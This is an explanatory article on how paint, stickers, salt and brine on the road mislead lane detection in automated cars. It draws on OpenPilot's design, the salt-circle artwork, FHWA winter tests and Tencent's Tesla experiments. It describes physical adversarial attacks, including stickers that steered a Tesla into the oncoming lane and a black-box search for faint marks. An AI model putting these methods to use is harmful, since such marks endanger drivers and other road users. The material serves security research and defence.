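# Paint and Salt on the Road: How Surface Markings Mislead Automated Vehicles

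## How an automated car reads the road surface

An automated vehicle is a car, van or lorry in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. To keep the vehicle in its lane, the software usually looks for the painted lines in images from a front camera. Anyone can add white marks to the asphalt with cheap materials such as paint, stickers or salt, and so change what the car steers by without touching the car. Security researchers have studied this since the mid-2010s, as a small branch of research on attacks against robots and their sensors. Their findings also matter for marks that aren't meant to mislead, such as leftover lines at roadworks.

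### From picture to steering wheel

Automated lane centering steers a car along the middle of the detected lane while the driver supervises. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail how one such system works. The system is OpenPilot, an open-source program that takes over from a car's built-in cruise control. The version studied is several years old, and newer end-to-end driving models combine most of its stages into a single neural network, but considering the stages separately is still the easiest way to see where a mark on the road causes errors.

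The camera supplies 20 pictures a second. Software crops each one to the area that shows the road surface and anything on it, because a detector works faster and more accurately on a small picture with little else in it. In OpenPilot, the cropped picture measures 512 by 256 pixels.

A lane detector, here a neural network, then estimates where the lines run. It produces three curves: the left line, the right line, and a driving path that the network predicts directly. For each curve, it gives a sideways position and an uncertainty at 192 points, one for every metre ahead, plus one confidence score for the whole curve. The three curves together make 1,155 numbers per picture. The network also carries over some information from the previous picture, which steadies the output because lane lines hardly change shape in a twentieth of a second.

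Points are awkward to steer by, so the software fits a smooth curve through them. If *d* is the distance ahead and *y* the sideways position, the left line becomes a cubic polynomial:

y_left(d) = a₀ + a₁d + a₂d² + a₃d³

The right line gets four coefficients of its own. Roughly speaking, a₀ says how far away the line is at the car's own position, a₁ at what angle it runs, and the remaining two how it bends. The path midway between the lines is the average of the two curves:

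y_path(d) = ½ [y_left(d) + y_right(d)]

OpenPilot blends this midpoint with the path the network predicted directly, giving more weight to the curves with higher confidence. A controller then searches for the steering angle that will follow the blended path most closely, given the car's speed and current steering angle.

The last stage limits how quickly the controller can turn the steering. OpenPilot sends a steering command every hundredth of a second, and on the vehicles that Sato and colleagues examined, each command could change the angle by at most 0.25 degrees. The controller sends five commands between pictures, so misreading a single picture can change the steering angle by no more than 1.25 degrees. At 45 mph (about 72 km/h), that moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. This is harmless, so a misreading has to last over many pictures to be dangerous. A mark on the road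 is well suited to causing a lasting misreading because it stays in view as the car approaches.

The midpoint rule is still used, at least in research vehicles. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a model car that averages the coefficients of its left and right curves, using quadratics instead of cubics. Another small vehicle, described in *Vision-Based Lane Following and Traffic Sign Recognition for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), finds its lane without a neural network. It locates the lane boundaries at the peaks of a histogram, takes the centre between them, and converts the car's offset from that centre into a steering angle with a fixed upper bound. Neither vehicle is evidence of how the cars now on sale work.

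Lane detection has changed much more. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift from detecting lines in the camera image to detecting them in a top-down view measured in metres, and then to producing map-like output that also records how lanes connect. Newer detectors therefore have more context, which might help them recognise a stray line as out of place. The survey still lists faded markings and regional differences in lane painting among the open problems.

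### One misread line, in numbers

When a car is in the middle of a lane 3.6 m wide, a common width on American highways, the left line is 1.8 m to its left and the right line is 1.8 m to its right. Counting left as positive, the midpoint between the lines is (1.8 − 1.8) / 2 = 0, so the car goes straight.

If the detector places the right line only 0.6 m away, the midpoint becomes (1.8 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.6 m, and the path moves 0.6 m to the left. Averaging halves the detector's 1.2 m error in the position of one line.

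How serious a sideways shift is depends on how much room the car has in its lane. Sato and colleagues calculated this margin for a Toyota RAV4, including its mirrors. On the highway, the car touches the lane line after drifting 0.735 m, so a 0.6 m shift leaves 13.5 cm. On a local road with a 2.7 m lane, the margin is 0.285 m, and the same shift would put the mirror more than 30 cm over the line.

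How far the car drifts depends on whether the error stays fixed to the road or moves with the car. If a false line is fixed to the asphalt, then once the car has moved 0.6 m to the left, the true left line and the false line are each 1.2 m away, on opposite sides. The midpoint rule now gives an offset of zero, so the software makes no further correction even though the car is well off centre. But if a pattern on the road makes the detector always place the right line 0.6 m from the car, the drift continues until the left line is also 0.6 m away, which puts the car 1.2 m from its proper path. Only a closed-loop test, in which the car's steering changes what its camera records next, can distinguish the two cases, because a test on stored pictures gives the same first result for both.

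The detector can also place a line correctly beside the car but get its bend wrong. An error of 0.001 per metre in one line's coefficient a₂ has no effect at the bumper, but 30 m ahead it shifts that line by 0.9 m and the path by 0.45 m.

Blending in the network's own predicted path may reduce the error. If the path and the lane lines were weighted equally and the path stayed central, the 0.6 m shift would shrink to 0.3 m. However, the network derives both from the same image, so a mark that corrupts one may well corrupt the other. A better controller does not help either. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) presents a camera-only controller that holds its path through tight curves without a lasting offset. This is an improvement when the path is right, but such a controller should also follow a wrong path more exactly.

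### What a flat white mark gives each sensor

A camera detects a white mark as a bright patch against darker asphalt. Zhao and colleagues find cameras effective for lane markings where the visual contrast is strong. A stranger's paint needs only that contrast to pass as a lane marking, because a stripe's brightness doesn't indicate who painted it.

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and it also records how strongly each pulse returns. Paint is too thin to show up in the distances, so software has to detect road markings from the strength of the return. Road-marking paint contains small glass beads. According to *Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (2022), these are expected to reflect the laser more strongly than asphalt or concrete does, which lets software pick out the lines in any light. Salt and ordinary paint have no beads and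 probably stand out less.

Lidar cannot expose a fake line by its lack of height, because a genuine line has no height either. The lack of height is evidence only when the camera software has taken the mark for something solid, such as a kerb or an object in the road, which should have changed the distances that lidar measures.

Radar cannot detect current road paint, according to *Road lane/edge marker for Automotive Radars*, a University of Michigan notice for an invention. The university is promoting a substitute, but other engineers evidently see the same problem. In *Detection of conductive lane markers using mmWave FMCW automotive radar*, Greisman, Hashtrudi-Zaad and Marshall (2021) turned to electrically conductive paint so that the radar units already fitted to self-driving vehicles could find lane marks in snow and heavy rain. *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous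 Vehicle Radars* (2026) reviews reflectors that others have designed for the road surface, including a low-profile one that works only within an angle of 3.5 degrees. Ordinary automotive radar also outputs very few points after its internal processing. Carmakers typically use those points only for moving things such as vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, according to *Road Boundary Estimation Using Sparse Automotive Radar Inputs* (2023), although the method in that paper did recover road boundaries from them with a mean error of no more than 11 cm. Such radar might therefore help a car locate the edge of the road, but not a painted line in the middle.

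### Two senses of spoofing

Security researchers call many of these attacks sensor spoofing, and they use the term in two ways. In the strict sense, spoofing means feeding a sensor a counterfeit signal. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, defines it as using hardware to fabricate or inject signals while the sensors are collecting data. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2022), a survey of AI security in autonomous driving, lists false laser returns and false radar and satellite signals as sensor attacks, along with light that an attacker shines into the sensor "rather than the environment".

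In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015), Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues attacked two commercial products in a laboratory: a MobilEye C2-270 driver-assistance camera and an ibeo LUX 3 lidar. They used commodity hardware that they priced at under 60 dollars. To mislead the lidar, they received its pulses and sent laser pulses back after a delay. A later return means a greater distance, so the lidar registered copies of a wall at 40, 50 and 70 m, although the real wall was one metre away. Its tracking software classed the phantom walls as large unknown objects and occasionally as a car, but could not track them consistently. It gave one phantom three new identities in less than half a second.

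The team used a cruder attack on the camera, shining lasers and LEDs at it until the picture washed out. In one trial, the camera faced a tablet playing recorded road footage, and it no longer detected the vehicle ahead once the laser was on it. This attack blinds the camera without feeding it a counterfeit signal. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), another survey with the same abbreviation in its title, distinguishes such jamming from spoofing because jamming only blocks data and gives an attacker little control.

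Petit and colleagues worked indoors, ran no range tests on the lidar, and had no access to the driving decisions of a complete vehicle. They expected similar results outdoors but did not test this. Delays in their equipment also prevented them from placing a false return closer than about 20 m. Ten years later, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that faking an object within 5 m remains difficult against modern lidar and robust detection software. They add that in any attack on a vehicle, a sensor error matters only if it persists through the comparison with other sensors and the planning stage, and changes what the vehicle physically does.

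In the loose sense, spoofing also includes changes to the scene itself, such as painting lines or pouring salt on the road. Xu and colleagues define spoofing as the injection of fake data into sensors, but their table of attacks lists stickers aimed at traffic lanes under camera spoofing. The camera correctly records a salt line as a white line on the ground, and the error arises only when software interprets it as a lane boundary.

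Petit and colleagues suggest that a lidar could vary or skip its pulses at random, so that a forger could not time false signals to match them. Such defenses do not help against paint, because it involves no forged signal. Someone painting a road also doesn't have to aim at a moving car, which Petit and colleagues expected to be the main difficulty in attacking cameras outdoors. They mention in one sentence that extra painted lines can confuse lane detection, as already happens at road construction sites, but they did not test this.

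### With a driver and without one

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation in six levels, from 0 to 5. Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel (2024), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that up to Level 3 the driver is the fail-safe, while a Level 5 vehicle would drive itself everywhere with no human oversight. Automated lane centering is Level 2, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driverless taxi is Level 4, which means it drives itself, but only within set limits, such as one district of a city.

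In a supervised car, the driver has to react before the drift becomes dangerous. Sato and colleagues allow 2.5 seconds for this, based on a Californian handbook for commercial drivers that gives 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 to act. At 65 mph the car covers more than 70 m in that time. The figure is for braking, but they argue that it also applies to a driver who has handed over the steering, and that it probably underestimates the time drivers need. They cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system failed. A driver with both hands on the wheel might well feel the pull sooner.

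A driverless car has no driver to notice when a false line steers it wrong, but it usually has more to check the line against. Zhang and colleagues describe self-driving cars as locating themselves on detailed maps and relying heavily on combining several sensors. A false line would have to override all of that before the car moved sideways. However, a car that cannot reconcile its sources may stop, and Petit and colleagues list forcing a vehicle into a safe stop among an attacker's possible motives. A stripe that briefly alarms a driver supervising an automated car could leave an empty taxi stopped in the road until someone comes to move it.

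Road marks can cause four kinds of failure. The software may treat a mark as a line the car must not cross and prevent a safe movement, which is the idea behind the salt circle of 2017. It may report a false lane, a line that the road authority did not paint, as when researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent misled Tesla's Autopilot with white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. It may report a bent lane, in which another pattern on the road shifts or curves the detected shape of real, unaltered lines. Or it may make an obstacle error, so that the car brakes for a flat mark or fails to brake for something solid.

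## Salt on the road: the 2017 salt circle and winter brine

The idea that a white line could hold an automated car in place comes from an artwork. On 14 March 2017, the artist James Bridle poured a circle of salt around a car near Mount Parnassus in central Greece for *Autonomous Trap 001*. Road crews also spray brine before snowfall, and it dries into pale stripes of salt. In both cases, lane software has to deal with white material that isn't paint. Direct tests on salt are missing, so most of the evidence comes from snow, and only some of it applies to salt.

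### The artwork and its retellings

Bridle (2017) lists *Autonomous Trap 001* as the "performance of a salt circle trap". The trap is a solid ring inside a dashed one. On ordinary roads in many countries, drivers may cross this pair of lines from the dashed side but not from the solid side. In *Failing to Distinguish between a Tractor Trailer and the Bright White Sky*, an essay on self-driving cars, Bridle (2019) concludes that any car that follows the rules of the road "may enter, but cannot leave" the ring.

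A story from Bologna partly inspired the trap. In October 1978, activists copied a key to the city's traffic lights and turned every light red on the day the Italian prime minister was due to speak. Traffic locked up and, according to Bridle, the prime minister never left the airport. Both tricks relied on drivers who obey signals, but the activists used real traffic lights, whereas salt has to be mistaken for a road marking.

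Museums have described the photograph as if it showed a trapped self-driving car. Science Gallery London's exhibition text, *Autonomous Trap 001*, says "The car is trapped" and that it cannot leave without breaking its programming. *Autonomous Trap 001*, from the ZKM museum in Karlsruhe, also describes a vehicle that relies on machine vision and cannot get out.

Bridle's own account is different. In Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, the interviewer asked whether the car was really autonomous or only conceptual. Bridle answered that they had no self-driving car, and that the car in the picture was a research vehicle for building one. In the 2019 essay, Bridle describes fitting a car with several cheap webcams and a homemade accelerometer on the steering wheel, then driving it around the Greek mountains for several weeks while a laptop on the passenger seat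 recorded position, speed, steering angle and the view ahead. Bridle later fed the recordings to an open-source machine-learning system, which learned to imitate the driving.

On this account, a person steered the car in the salt to collect examples. The confusion is understandable because the caption to a film from the same project mentions a drive by a self-driving car. Bridle also told Vice that they wouldn't entirely trust what they had built, although they thought the principles were sound. None of the sources consulted reports that Bridle or anyone else tested the ring on a commercial vehicle.

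### Whether the ring would hold a car

The trap works only if four conditions hold. The camera software must classify salt as paint, and the lane detector must accept a tight closed curve as a line. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, must treat solid lines as uncrossable. The trap also fails if another sensor or a person overrules the planner.

The claim that salt can pass for paint is the easiest of these to believe. Camera software looks for bright material with clear edges against darker asphalt, and a thick line of dry salt is at least bright. The nearest documented case involves snow, which is also white and loose. Mazda warns in an owner's manual that lingering snow may cause its lane departure warning system to pick up "a misleading line". Poured salt has a more ragged edge than paint, which might make the software less likely to mistake it for a marking.

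The closed curve is a much bigger problem. The version of OpenPilot described earlier gives each lane line one sideways position for every metre ahead. Suppose the car stands at the centre of a ring of radius *R*. At a distance *d* ahead, the ring lies equally far to the left and to the right:

y_left(d) = +√(R² − d²)

y_right(d) = −√(R² − d²)

At 0.6*R* ahead, each side of the ring is 0.8*R* from the car's centre line. At 0.8*R* ahead it is 0.6*R* away, and at *R* the two sides meet in front of the car. The cubic curves that OpenPilot fits to its lane lines cannot follow this shape properly, because at the meeting point the salt runs straight across the car's path. If the software nevertheless treated the two halves as a left line and a right line, the midpoint rule would give:

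y_path(d) = ½ [√(R² − d²) − √(R² − d²)] = 0

A path of zero leads straight ahead, over the salt and out of the ring. Automated lane centering steers for the middle of whatever lane it detects, and describing lines as curves works worst for the part of the ring that should stop the car. The curves also don't record whether a line is solid or dashed, so the calculation leaves out the rule against crossing a solid line, which the trap depends on.

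This conclusion comes from geometry, not from a test. A real network might report low confidence in both lines and leave the steering to the driver. Newer detectors that produce map-like output could represent a ring, because they don't have to give each line a single position per metre. But they are presumably trained on roads where lines run along the lane, so it is unclear how they would label a ring around the car.

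*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*, by Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz, provides some evidence on whether software in cars with driver assistance treats a solid line as absolute. It reports on a series of track tests for the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). In July 2020 the team drove two production cars through a mock work zone, where barrels on either side guided them across a solid line into the next lane. One car, which had eight cameras, made it through in 22 of 39 runs. Its results varied with the conditions, from ten successes in eleven runs with a crosswind to none in nine on a wet road at night.

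The other car had a single forward camera. It did not detect a barrel in any of its 37 runs, and each run ended with the driver taking over or the car reaching the barrels. Photographs of one run show it following the lane markings until it nearly steers into the barrels. This comes closest to the behaviour the trap depends on, but the car followed the lines because it had detected nothing else to follow, not because it was obeying a rule against crossing them.

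Boyapati and colleagues also tested a lane that a solid line gradually closed from the left, so that the cars had to move right across a dashed line. In all ten runs on a dry road, the eight-camera car crossed the solid line by more than five feet (1.5 m) and ended up on the wrong side of it. According to a summary at the front of the chapter, this car changed lanes smoothly in all conditions, but the detailed results contradict that. In other runs, the same car crossed a solid line where it should have. InsideEVs' *Watch Tesla's FSD Beta Handle Improperly Painted Lane Lines* describes a video in which a car using Tesla's software copes well with badly painted lines on a new road surface, but one video that someone chose to post is weak evidence of how the software usually behaves.

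A driverless car probably gives traffic rules more weight than these supervised cars did. But a planner that could never cross a solid line would get stuck behind a broken-down lorry, so its designers have a strong reason to allow exceptions.

The last condition fails in a car with a driver, who can steer over the salt. A driverless car usually has lane cues other than paint, and may be able to call for remote assistance. At most, the ring might make such a car stop and wait for help. Even a temporary stop could be enough for a protester who wants to slow down a taxi service, which is one use Bridle had in mind. They told Vice that they saw no reason why the cab drivers of the future shouldn't chalk white lines on side streets to derail the self-driving Ubers that were putting them out of work.

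### Brine that dries white

Salt lines are already common on winter roads, though not as deliberate traps. When a motorist posted a photograph of white stripes on a highway and asked what they were, Arizona's transportation department, ADOT, explained that they were brine, which crews apply before a storm so that ice takes longer to bond to the road. The brine can be made with sodium chloride, and Mental Floss' *What Are Those Weird White Stripes You See on the Road* also lists magnesium chloride and calcium chloride.

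Brine trucks leave stripes parallel to the lane because they spray thin streams from a row of spaced nozzles. The water evaporates and leaves salt crystals, which scatter light and look white against the asphalt. ADOT's road weather manager says the brine usually dries quickly. Since crews spray ahead of the snow, cars may drive on dry, striped roads for some time before the storm arrives.

Dried brine could cause the detector to report a salt stripe as a lane line, or to miss a real line because the salt has whitened the road around it.

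A car can stay centered even when its detector mistakes brine stripes for lane lines. In the 3.6 m lane from before, the true lines are 1.8 m to each side of the center. If there are brine stripes 1.2 m to each side and the detector reports both instead of the lines, the midpoint is (1.2 − 1.2) / 2 = 0 and the car stays in the middle. If it reports the true line on the left and a stripe on the right, the midpoint moves (1.8 − 1.2) / 2 = 0.3 m to the left. A truck that sprays from the middle of the lane leaves a symmetrical pattern, which gives some protection. Trouble seems more likely where the truck changed lanes or took an exit, because its stripes then cross the real lines and lead out of the lane.

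For the whitened road, the useful quantity is the contrast ratio, which expresses how far a line stands out from the surface beside it. Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, use the Michelson form (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). If *L_m* is the brightness of the marking and *L_b* that of the background, then:

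C_M = (L_m − L_b) / (L_m + L_b)

If a line has a brightness of 120 in the camera image and clean asphalt has 30, the contrast is (120 − 30) / (120 + 30) = 0.6. If salt then whitens the asphalt to 80 without changing the line, the contrast drops to (120 − 80) / (120 + 80) = 0.2, a third of its original value.

The older Weber form divides the same difference by the background alone, which gives 3.0 before the salt and 0.5 after it. Certad and colleagues rejected it because it has no upper limit. They also mention an earlier claim that driver assistance needs a Weber contrast above 2.0, a threshold the salted road in the example falls far below. That threshold equals a Michelson contrast of 0.5, which looks far too strict given their own measurements.

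Certad and colleagues measured the contrast of lane markings on a closed proving ground in Austria, using the video from which an open-source driver-assistance program was finding its lane. On a dry road in daylight, the two types of marking they tested had contrasts of only 0.25 and 0.19, but the program still detected them with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.76. At night on a dry road, the contrast was more than twice as high, at 0.55 to 0.66, but detection was no better. Low contrast coincided with failure only in rain or on a wet road with glare, where contrast fell below 0.1 and the probability of detection ranged from 0.39 to 0.87. They found no minimum contrast that separated success from failure, and attribute this to the software also relying on edges and other features of the road.

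A fall in contrast to 0.2 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the line is lost. But the example starts from a favorable contrast of 0.6, which the team measured at night. In daylight they measured about 0.25, which corresponds to a line brightness of 120 on asphalt of 72. If salt brightens that asphalt by the same 50 units, it reaches 122 and the line almost disappears. Salt that also settles on the line would change the result again. The brightness values in these calculations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much dried brine whitens a road in a camera image.

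### Automated cars on a winter test track

The FHWA tests are a better guide to how cars behave on a winter road. Boyapati and colleagues ran them at a proving ground in Ohio, first for a week in July 2020 and then between 28 January and 3 March 2021. They withheld the names of the vehicles and did not set out to pass or fail them. The cars are now more than five years old, so the results are weak evidence about the newest software.

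In one summer test of stray road marks, the team laid two strips of black tape that veered out of the lane like skid marks from hard braking. The track already had many real skid marks. The two production cars then drove past at 45 mph (72 km/h) in dry conditions, in the wet by day and in the wet at night. They kept to their lane in all 55 runs. In the wet at night, the eight-camera car drifted off centre at the marks in all nine of its runs, but always by less than a foot (30 cm). A column in the results table lists those nine runs as having followed the brake marks, but the comment beside it contradicts this.

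The winter tests used one production car with eight cameras and one prototype that located itself with lidar and a detailed map, then followed a path that the team had programmed in advance. The prototype was Level 3, which means it drives itself while a person stands ready to take over. On a straight stretch of road, Boyapati and colleagues recorded these results:

| Road surface | Camera car kept its lane | Lidar-and-map prototype kept its lane |
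|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 7 of 7 runs | 7 of 7 runs |
| Snow with tyre ruts | 0 of 7 runs | 6 of 7 runs |
| Ploughed lane, lines still under snow | 7 of 7 runs | 7 of 7 runs |
| Ice | 7 of 7 runs | 7 of 7 runs |

The standard for a successful run was generous, allowing the car to stray up to 2.8 feet (85 cm) from its path. In the track's 12-foot (3.66 m) lanes, a car the size of the Toyota RAV4 that strayed that far would have a mirror over the line and its body just short of it.

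In the tyre ruts, the camera car made no steering errors because its steering function never switched on. Boyapati and colleagues attributed this failure to a lack of contrast, since snow covered the lines. But snow also covered the lines in the ploughed lane, where the car succeeded every time. It must have been using something other than paint there, most likely the edges left by the plough. Its behaviour on ice also suggests that it used ploughed edges. It wandered where a ploughed side road joined, and the team suspected that the software had mistaken the opening for a wider lane.

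The car was supposed to drive straight across an intersection and continue in the same lane on the far side, where the snow had ruts in it. In all seven runs, it veered into the neighbouring lane, and Boyapati and colleagues concluded that a ridge of snow had misled it. It also slowed abruptly from 25 to 9 mph on the way. The team thought avoiding the ridge was sensible, since it was too high for the car's ground clearance, but considered the unplanned lane change potentially dangerous.

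The prototype did not depend on lines and coped much better, but in one run through the ruts its estimated position on the map was more than 80 feet (24 m) from its path when it was actually about five feet away.

Each condition had only seven runs, and the track had no other traffic. FHWA's *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather*, a short summary of the project, gives speeds of 15 to 45 mph for the winter tests. Boyapati and colleagues acknowledge that the cars drove more slowly in bad conditions than on a dry road.

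ITS International reports that two earlier rounds, in March 2018 and January 2019, used five production cars. Those cars detected lane lines in the vast majority of runs despite rain and water on the road, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022). The Austrian results were less encouraging, but the Austrian tests used different cars and software, and some combined water with glare.

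### From snow to salt

None of the FHWA's winter conditions included salt or brine, and not all of the results for snow apply to them. Dried brine forms no ridges or banks, so the lane change at the intersection is a poor guide to its effects. It also doesn't bury lane lines. Loss of contrast is the effect that snow and salt are most likely to share, but its size is unknown for salt. Brake marks, like brine stripes, are flat and run roughly along the road, so the successful runs past the black tape are mildly reassuring. But the tape was dark and there were only two strips, whereas brine leaves a row of pale stripes that look more like lane lines.

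Lidar may also have trouble with winter roads. In *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ariram, Pekkala and colleagues (2024) recorded two Finnish roads in autumn and winter, though they did not look at salt. Painted markings and snow both showed up brighter than the road in their lidar images, so brightness alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish a strip of snow from a painted line.

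Carmakers already warn about some of these problems in their manuals. The Mazda manual lists lingering snow, temporary lines at roadworks, shade and water-filled grooves as possible sources of a misleading line. It also warns of trouble where two or more lines lie next to each other. Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* lists low contrast between line and road, snowy surfaces, and faint or multiple markings left over from repairs. It adds that the system may recognise kerbs and guard rails as white lines. Neither company mentions salt in these lists, but brine stripes fit several of the descriptions because they leave pale parallel lines and reduce contrast. The warnings show what manufacturers consider possible, and may also be there for legal reasons, but they don't show how often the problems occur.

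The closest thing to a report of brine stripes misleading a car is a post about tar on a forum for Tesla owners. In *Autopilot Weaves in lanes with tar road repairs*, a driver describes a stretch of interstate where crews had filled long cracks beside the lane marking with wavy lines of tar. The driver's Model S kept weaving on Autopilot, apparently because the software switched between the white line and the tar as the edge of the lane. The story is unverified, but it matches the lopsided case from the brine example, in which the software could mistake a false line for the real one on only one side of the lane.

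No controlled test of brine stripes has been found. Road agencies are interested in related questions. *Autonomous vehicles*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, describes experiments with an automated car on highways and local roads, prompted partly by the problem of lines partly covered by snow. A brine test would be easier to arrange than most winter tests because it needs no snow. A team could drive the same cars along the same dry lane before and after a truck sprayed it, and include a stretch where the truck pulled out of the lane.

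## Small markings mistaken for a lane line

There is little evidence that the tar and brine laid by road crews mislead cars. The evidence is better for small marks placed deliberately, because researchers stuck them to the ground in front of a real Tesla and filmed the car steering by them. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a white paper from Tencent Keen Security Lab, describes the first tests, and a peer-reviewed sequel followed in 2021. Both studies used Tesla software from early 2018, so they are of little use for judging the cars now on sale.

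### Hiding a line and inventing one

The lab tested a Model S 75 running version 2018.6.1 of Tesla's Autopilot, whose lane-centering function is called Autosteer. The researchers had already broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so they could feed it altered pictures and read the lane detector's output. They needed this access only to study the detector, since a mark on the road affects any car whose camera records it, even one that hasn't been hacked.

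Tesla's network produced an image of 640 by 416 values, whereas OpenPilot's produced a list of points. Each value in the image was the network's confidence that a lane line passed through that spot. Later stages traced lines through the image, discarded apparent false detections and placed the remaining lines on a map that the car built as it drove. The controller used this map to steer.

The researchers first tried to hide a real line. The detector missed the left line when they added heavy noise over it in camera images, but with weaker noise it detected almost the same line as before. They then placed patches around a line on a real road, and the car's display showed only the right-hand line. The attack worked, but Tencent Keen Security Lab thought a driver would notice even the smallest change that succeeded. It concluded that hiding a line from a moving Tesla with unobtrusive marks would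 be difficult.

Much smaller changes were enough to create a false lane line. When the team drew three tiny squares in a camera picture, the detector reported a lane line with high confidence. For the road test, the team stuck "some small stickers" on the ground in an intersection but did not report how many. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane line and followed them into the oncoming lane.

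Both attacks fooled the detector on the road, but only the false line is reported to have steered the car the wrong way, and only it used marks that a driver might overlook. The white paper doesn't say how many times the team ran either test, so it's unclear how reliably the attacks worked.

### The search for faint marks

Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) studied the false line in more detail in *Too Good to Be Safe*, using the same car model and software version. Five of the eight authors worked at Keen Security Lab, so this is not an independent replication. The team looked for marks that were as faint as possible to a person but still made the detector produce a strong line. The attack was black-box, meaning they could change the input image and read the output but did not rely on knowing how the network worked inside.

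They scored each candidate by dividing the strength of the false line by the visibility of the mark:

S = V_lane / V_mark

V_lane is the sum of the detector's confidence over all the pixels of the false line. V_mark is the sum of the extra brightness that the mark adds to each pixel of the camera image. If a mark brightens 500 pixels by 20 levels each, V_mark is 10,000. Halving the extra brightness reduces V_mark to 5,000 and doubles the score, provided the false line stays equally strong. A mark that produces no false line scores zero.

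Added brightness is only a rough measure of what a driver would notice, since people also notice edges and things that look out of place. Jing and colleagues describe their marks as hard for a person to spot, but none of their six research questions involved showing the marks to drivers. They had to use white stickers on the road because they could not control brightness as precisely as in a digital picture. The stickers probably stood out more than the faintest marks from the search.

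The team compared five search methods: particle swarm optimisation, beetle antennae search, a combination of these two called beetle swarm optimisation, artificial bee colony and simulated annealing. All of them try out candidates and use the scores to choose the next ones. Particle swarm optimisation worked best, with the highest single score and the highest average among the top ten. It moves a group of 30 candidates through the range of possible marks, steering each one towards both its own best result so far and the group's best. The bee colony method settled sooner, but on much lower scores.

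The team also tried starting with a large mark and shrinking it step by step. That took 1,262 trials to reach a score of 369, whereas the particle swarm reached 450 in 87. The difference may matter less in practice than it appears to, because trials are quick. Each one took at least a second on the car in the lab's 2019 experiments on Tesla's automatic wipers. At one second per trial, shrinking the mark would take 21 minutes and the particle swarm about a minute and a half. Access to the detector's output is a bigger obstacle for an attacker, and Tencent Keen Security Lab reports that Tesla closed the security hole it had used in version 2018.24.

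The search succeeded on all five camera pictures tested. The best marks scored 579 and 563 in the two scenes with clean ground and no distracting objects, but only 108 where the ground was dirty and other objects were in view. Stray material on the road seems to make a faint mark less effective, so dried brine might partly mask a small sticker.

### Five metres off course

Jing and colleagues tested the stickers on the road by driving towards them and recording 60 output images between 15 m and 3 m away. The stickers produced a false line in the detector's output in both bright and dark surroundings, whereas projected images, according to the team, need darkness to work. The false line also lasted over many images, which is necessary to move a car any distance.

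The team then tested the steering at a crossroads, where the painted lines stop. The car was in Autosteer and averaged more than 40 km/h. On the approach, the detector correctly identified the line in the middle of the road as the car's left boundary. At the crossroads, it mistook the stickers for a lane line, and the car swerved left to follow them. The middle line on the far side was now to the car's right, so the detector identified it as the right boundary. The car ended up 5.1 m from its proper path, more than two and a half times its own width, and followed the painted middle line along the oncoming lane.

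The paper describes one filmed run and gives no success rate. It argues that a driver could not have reacted in time, because the car moved 5.1 m sideways in 0.918 seconds and drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to something unexpected.

The figure of 0.918 seconds looks like a calculation rather than a measurement. At 40 km/h, a car covers 11.1 m a second. If it is already heading 30 degrees away from the direction of the road, half of that speed is sideways, and 5.1 m takes 5.1 / 5.56 = 0.918 seconds, which is exactly the published value. But a car that is going straight has to turn first. Even if it accelerated sideways the whole way, it would need:

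2 × 5.1 / 0.918² = 12.1 m/s²

This is 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, and more than ordinary tyres can usually manage.

For a more realistic estimate, suppose the car builds up sideways speed at 3 m/s² for half of the swerve and loses it at the same rate for the other half. The swerve then takes:

t = √(4 × 5.1 / 3) ≈ 2.6 seconds

A driver who reacts after 1.35 seconds would intervene when the car is about halfway across. One who takes the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow would intervene when the swerve is almost over. The researchers' argument therefore holds in a weaker form, since an alert driver could probably cut the swerve short, but perhaps not soon enough to avoid an oncoming car.

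### Why a good detector might report too much

Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that Tesla had trained its detector on many broken and partly covered lines to handle real roads. This would explain why the researchers found it so hard to hide a line, and might also explain why they could easily create a false one. A detector trained to recognize a whole line from a few remaining patches of paint may do the same with a few stickers. Jing and colleagues similarly argue that the detector was too sensitive rather than too weak, which is what the title of their paper refers to.

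A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the probability that a faint mark really is part of a lane line. Reporting a line that isn't there has a cost, C_false, and missing a real one has a cost, C_miss. On average, it is better to report a line when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranged, this gives a threshold for *p*:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a line and inventing one are equally bad, the probability threshold for calling a mark a line is 0.5. If missing a line is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2. A faint mark with a 0.3 probability of being a line then counts as one, even though it is more likely to be something else. Training a neural network on large numbers of worn lines can also make it more likely to label faint marks as lines, although it doesn't explicitly calculate how bad each mistake is.

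A better detector would reduce the trade-off by giving worn lines a high probability and stray marks a low one, for example by checking whether a mark fits with the lines before and after it. At a crossroads, the detector has fewer lines to compare the mark with.

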